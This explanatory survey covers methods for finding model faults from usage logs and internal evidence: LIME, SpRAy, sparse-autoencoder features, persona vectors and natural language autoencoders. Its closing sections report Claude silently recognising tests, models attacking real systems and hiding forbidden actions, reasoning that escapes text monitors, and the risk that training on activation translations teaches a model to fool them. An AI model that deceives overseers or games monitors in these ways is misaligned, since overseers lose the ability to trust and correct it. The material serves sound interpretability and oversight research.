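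This agreement is surprising, because Petri's scenarios test for dangerous behaviour such as deception or resisting oversight, while 3% of the WildChat samples consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave well that also holds when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. An evaluator could try to find out by comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's separate scores for deception and for more ordinary faults.

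Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Newer models tended to do better on both measures, and any two tests on which scores improve over time would produce similar rankings. Sheahan and Carroll had to use release dates to infer which models some points on the published Petri chart represented. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with an older judge, o3, barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

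### Missing conversations and who can check

The records behind all these studies leave out many conversations. OpenAI's forecasts exclude business customers, people who do not allow their data to be used for improving models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which do not appear in a user's history. People may well use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive subjects. Anthropic's pilot left out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through another company's product. If a firm sells a Bangla legal assistant built on either company's model, the published figures do not include its users' questions.

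Outsiders can check only part of the work. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly, so anyone can compare them with the rates reported later, but only OpenAI can measure those rates. The groups in Anthropic's pilot chose their own questions and were free to publish unwelcome answers, but they received only cluster descriptions and counts. Nobody, including Anthropic's staff, could read the conversations to check whether a category fitted. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

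More openness would put users' privacy at risk. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the pilot's output, and the team could not. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and found that its layers of protection can fail. They argue that the audit did not consider a strong enough attacker.

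One of Anthropic's responses to its audit is to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. That should make people harder to identify, but it will also hide more small groups. If Bangla conversations about law make up one in 10,000, a run on 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 of them. With a minimum of 50 users, they would either disappear from the results or become part of a broader cluster, where their error rate would have little effect on the average.

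## Evidence from inside the model

Records of real use contain what people asked a model and what it replied, but not why. A developer can also collect a reason or an internal measurement for each output and look for patterns. These patterns can reveal that a model gives right answers for a bad reason and will give wrong ones when conditions change.

### Choosing which explanations to read

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. If a program rates a film review as negative, "dull" might get a high score and "cinema" a score near zero. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced an attribution method called LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME deletes words from a text at random, runs the program on thousands of altered copies, and finds the word weights that minimise

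Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², summed over the copies z.

Here f(z) is the probability the program assigns to a category, g(z) is the sum of the weights of the words left in the copy, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME keeps only a few words, so a person can read the result quickly.

Nobody has time to read an explanation for every output. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which selects a few texts whose explanations together cover the most important words. If Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of text i, the importance of word j is

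Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).

The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The aim is to find the set of at most B texts with the highest coverage.

Suppose a program sorts messages into Christianity and atheism, and every weight is 0 or 1.

| Message | Posting | Host | Re | God | church |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
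| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

With B = 2, the procedure starts with message 2, whose three words have a total importance of 4.56. It then picks message 4, which adds 2, because messages 1 and 3 would add nothing. A developer who chose two messages at random would miss message 4 half the time. Finding the best set is too slow for large collections, but picking the text that adds the most at each step always gives at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

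A real program for this task got 94% of held-out messages right. Its explanations showed that it relied on words from the messages' headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. The program was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who went by the held-out score would have chosen the wrong one. People with no training in machine learning compared six explanations from each program and mostly chose the one that did better on the web pages. They did so more often when submodular pick had selected the messages than when the messages were random.

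In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a deliberately bad program on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Twelve students suggested that the program might be relying on snow before they saw explanations of the predictions, and 25 did afterward. The number who trusted the program fell from ten to three. Some of this change may have come from the students looking at the same photographs twice.

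LIME's explanations are estimates, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting them introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. But they can be quite accurate. When Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain simple programs that used at most ten words per review, it recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered.

### Clustering the explanations

With submodular pick, the developer has to spot the pattern. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) automated more of this work in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching.) Their method, SpRAy, passes an image classifier's output score backwards through its layers to divide it among the pixels, which produces a heatmap. SpRAy then clusters the heatmaps of many photographs,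 and a person looks at what each cluster has in common.

For one classifier, the heatmaps of horse photographs fell into four groups. The important pixels showed a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two groups, they showed a source tag, a line of text in the corner crediting the photograph's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

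Accuracy on the same photographs could not have revealed that the model relied on the tags. They appeared on horse photographs throughout the collection, so the model got the right answers on the test too. Slice discovery methods such as CB-SLICE group a model's errors, and there were few errors here to group. Tagged horses would even have had a negative lift, which looks like a strength. The fault matters only when the model is used on horse photographs without a tag or car photographs with one.

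SpRAy also found a fault that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied SpRAy to handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heatmaps formed two clear clusters, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape, though this planted fault was easy to find.

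A person still has to decide which clusters are faults. A heatmap shows which pixels mattered but not what the classifier detected in them, so the cluster with horses and riders does not show whether the classifier would recognise a horse alone.

### Why word scores suit long replies badly

These methods were built for programs that give one short output per input. A language model generates each word of a reply separately, from the prompt and the words it has already generated. A 500-word reply to a 1,000-word prompt therefore needs about 625,000 scores, one for each pairing of a reply word with a word before it. A developer could instead compute one score per prompt word for the reply as a whole, 1,000 in total, but these would not show which part of the prompt led to a particular mistake.

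LIME also takes a lot of computation. Explaining 1,000 graded answers would take five million runs of the model at 5,000 altered copies per explanation, a number Ribeiro and colleagues used. The explanations would be hard to cluster too, because two prompts that cause the same failure may have no words in common, whereas a source tag tends to be in the same corner of every photograph.

### Counting features across a dataset

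Current methods therefore look for concepts instead of words. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the token's activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. It computes

a = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = W′a + b′,

where x is the activation, a lists the strength of every feature, σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Many of the resulting features are active on text with a shared meaning, such as mentions of dogs. A language model then labels each feature after reading some phrases that activate it and some that do not.

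Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such features to survey large sets of text. They ran each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of 61,521 labelled features it activated. To compare two sets, they subtracted the share of texts that activated a feature in one set from the share in the other. The activations come from the reader, not the model that wrote the text. A developer can therefore use this method to study a model whose weights are secret, but learns nothing directly about what happened inside that model.

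In the running example, suppose one feature is active on exactly the 50 questions about law in Bangla. It is then active on 25 of the 100 wrong answers (25%) and 25 of the 900 right ones (2.8%). This 22-point difference would put it near the top of the list, even if nobody had labelled the questions by language or subject. But 61,521 tests at the 5% level can produce about 3,000 false alarms, so the developer needs a holdout set here even more than in an audit of 40 slices.

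Jiang and colleagues compared models and datasets rather than failures and successes. On 1,000 chat prompts, xAI's Grok-4 seemed, based on the features, to point out ambiguities and invite further conversation more often than nine other models. A language model then checked every reply and found differences of 20 and 46 percentage points in these two behaviors. The alternative of having language models look for differences directly was two to eight times as costly, and the differences they found were smaller on average.

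Features can capture how a text is written as well as what it is about. In a search for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about such loops, while the features returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. A developer looking for replies that hedge or flatter needs the second kind of result.

The same data can show which features occur together. Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information,

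log[p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

where p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts with each feature and p(i, j) is the share with both. The result is 1 if the features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. In the running example, 3% of answers concern the religious minority, 0.3% are offensive, and all the offensive ones concern that minority. If one feature tracked the subject and another tracked offensive text, the pair would score 0.60, about the cut-off that the researchers used. However, 61,521 features form about 1.9 billion pairs, and two features that each occur in just one answer score 1 if it happens to be the same answer.

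To test the method, the researchers added ten artificial texts with a planted pairing, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method found the pairings, while a language model only sometimes found them when the texts were shuffled. In a collection of real internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion.

They also found that the open model Tulu 3 had picked up an odd habit from its training data, which was using the phrase "I hope it is correct" in its answers. In 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt appeared together with a feature for "hope" in the reply, because many solutions included this phrase. Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu 3 produced the phrase, even on some programming questions that had several parts and mentioned a character. This habit is harmless,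 but the same method could reveal harmful ones.

The method cannot find a concept that is missing from the autoencoder's dictionary of 65,536 features. Jiang and colleagues think some labels may be missing because Goodfire, which made the autoencoder, removed many harmful features. If so, a search for unwanted content would be least effective at finding harmful concepts, which developers most need to find.

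### Scoring a model concept by concept

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* combines feature activations with grades. Its score for concept c on a benchmark is

Σᵢ mᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ,

where mᵢ is the grade on question i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the feature's average activation on that question. Suppose the feature has activations of 6, 3 and 1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. The concept's score is 4/10, or 40%, although the model got two of the three questions right.

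On ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored worst on concepts that included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, dates and times, and checking palindromes. According to the paper, some of these results confirm other researchers' earlier reports of similar weaknesses. The scores were also stable, typically changing by about 0.014 when a random fifth of the questions was dropped.

Stable scores can still be misinterpreted. None of the ten benchmarks mainly tests refusing requests, so a low score for "polite rejection" shows only that the model did badly on questions where that feature was active. The paper acknowledges that those questions may have been harder. A concept counts as a gap if its score is almost zero, which would happen if it were active on a single question and the model got that question wrong. A language model classified between 5% and 35% of the concepts as relevant to each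 benchmark.

A smaller study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), looked directly for features that separate failures from successes. It tested GPT-2 small, an early model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model is right about 80% of the time. One feature that normally responds to one concept was also active on an unrelated word with the same spelling, and its activity matched the failures almost perfectly. This suggests the model confused the two meanings, which a list of wrong answers would not have shown. But the word alone may have been enough to identify the failures, in which case a developer could have found the pattern by sorting the sentences by the words they contain.

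### Directions for character traits

A developer who already has a trait in mind can measure it without a dictionary of features. Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors for this in 2025. Each is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer can extract one automatically using only a written description of the trait.

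Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 prompts with five versions of an instruction to show the trait, and matching prompts that suppress it. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded replies that failed either check. They then averaged the activations at one layer over the words of each remaining reply. The vector is the difference between the two group averages,

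v = h̄₊ − h̄₋.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and malicious replies averaged (3, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The vector would be (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A new reply averaging (2.8, 5) would have a projection of 2.8, close to the malicious group's 3. A developer can compute this projection for millions of replies to monitor a model, or for every example in a training set to flag those that might teach the model the trait. Chen and others proposed both uses.

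To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added a multiple of v to the model's activations while it answered 20 new, neutral prompts, ten times each. They tested vectors from 17 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of its initial training on general text, and these early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished chatbot. The timing varied by trait. The effect of the malice vector levelled off early, while the humour vector had little effect even at the end. Later training to prefer good replies weakened the effect for malice and sycophancy but did not remove it.

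This is good evidence that the vectors can cause a trait, but weaker evidence that they can detect it. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so two quite different directions can both make a model more malicious. Monitors based on them could flag different replies. Different ways of eliciting a trait also produced vectors that captured different aspects of it.

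*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, recommends screening mainly with prompts that bring out a trait, then using the vectors to confirm the results. Predictions based on the vectors' geometry reached a rank correlation of about 0.6 across 32 traits.

### Translating activations into text

Features and vectors still leave developers with numbers to interpret, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as a reason for a newer approach. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which researchers train two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the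 description must have preserved much of the information.

The translations can contain things that the model did not write. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, they indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. Claude's written output showed suspicion of the benchmark far less often, so a developer who read only the output would have underestimated how often the model recognised it as a test.

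In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year towards research that is likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team used to aim to explain a network completely by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. One reason for the change is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what drove the model's decision when it acted, and internal evidence may show this. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from complete reverse-engineering, as Smith and others reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

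### Compared with reading the outputs

For many faults, the output is the best evidence. A reply that insults a religious minority is offensive, and a false answer to a legal question in Bangla is an error, whatever the model's activations were. Internal measurements help more when the same output could have a good or a bad cause, or when the model does not write out its reasoning.

The second situation is becoming more common. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. If this continues, text-only monitors will miss more. Lindsey gives this as a reason to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

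Internal evidence is harder to collect and check. Persona vectors and translations require access to the model's activations, which companies usually lack when they build on someone else's model. Someone also has to train the autoencoder, and its labels can be misleading. One of the most active features across the ten benchmarks in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* had the label "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". Either at least one benchmark contains a surprising amount of football or the label is wrong, and someone would have to read the examples to find out which. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that people read too much into feature labels and then accept strong claims after weak checks. It adds that failing to find a clean feature does not prove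 that the model lacks the concept, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or too small a dictionary.

Fluent translations are riskier because they read like a first-hand account. The training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation accurately, which a description could do even if it included a false detail. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the translations sometimes contain false claims and vary with the layer. It recommends independently confirming even recurring themes.

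The most convincing way to confirm a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by pasting the source tag onto an image of a car, and Jiang and colleagues by writing new prompts for Tulu 3. If a translation mentions a test, a developer could remove the clues that make the task look like one and measure whether the model behaves differently.

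Using the translations in training could make them less trustworthy. The same commentary warns against rewarding a model for activations whose translations look benign, because the model could learn to produce such activations without behaving any better.
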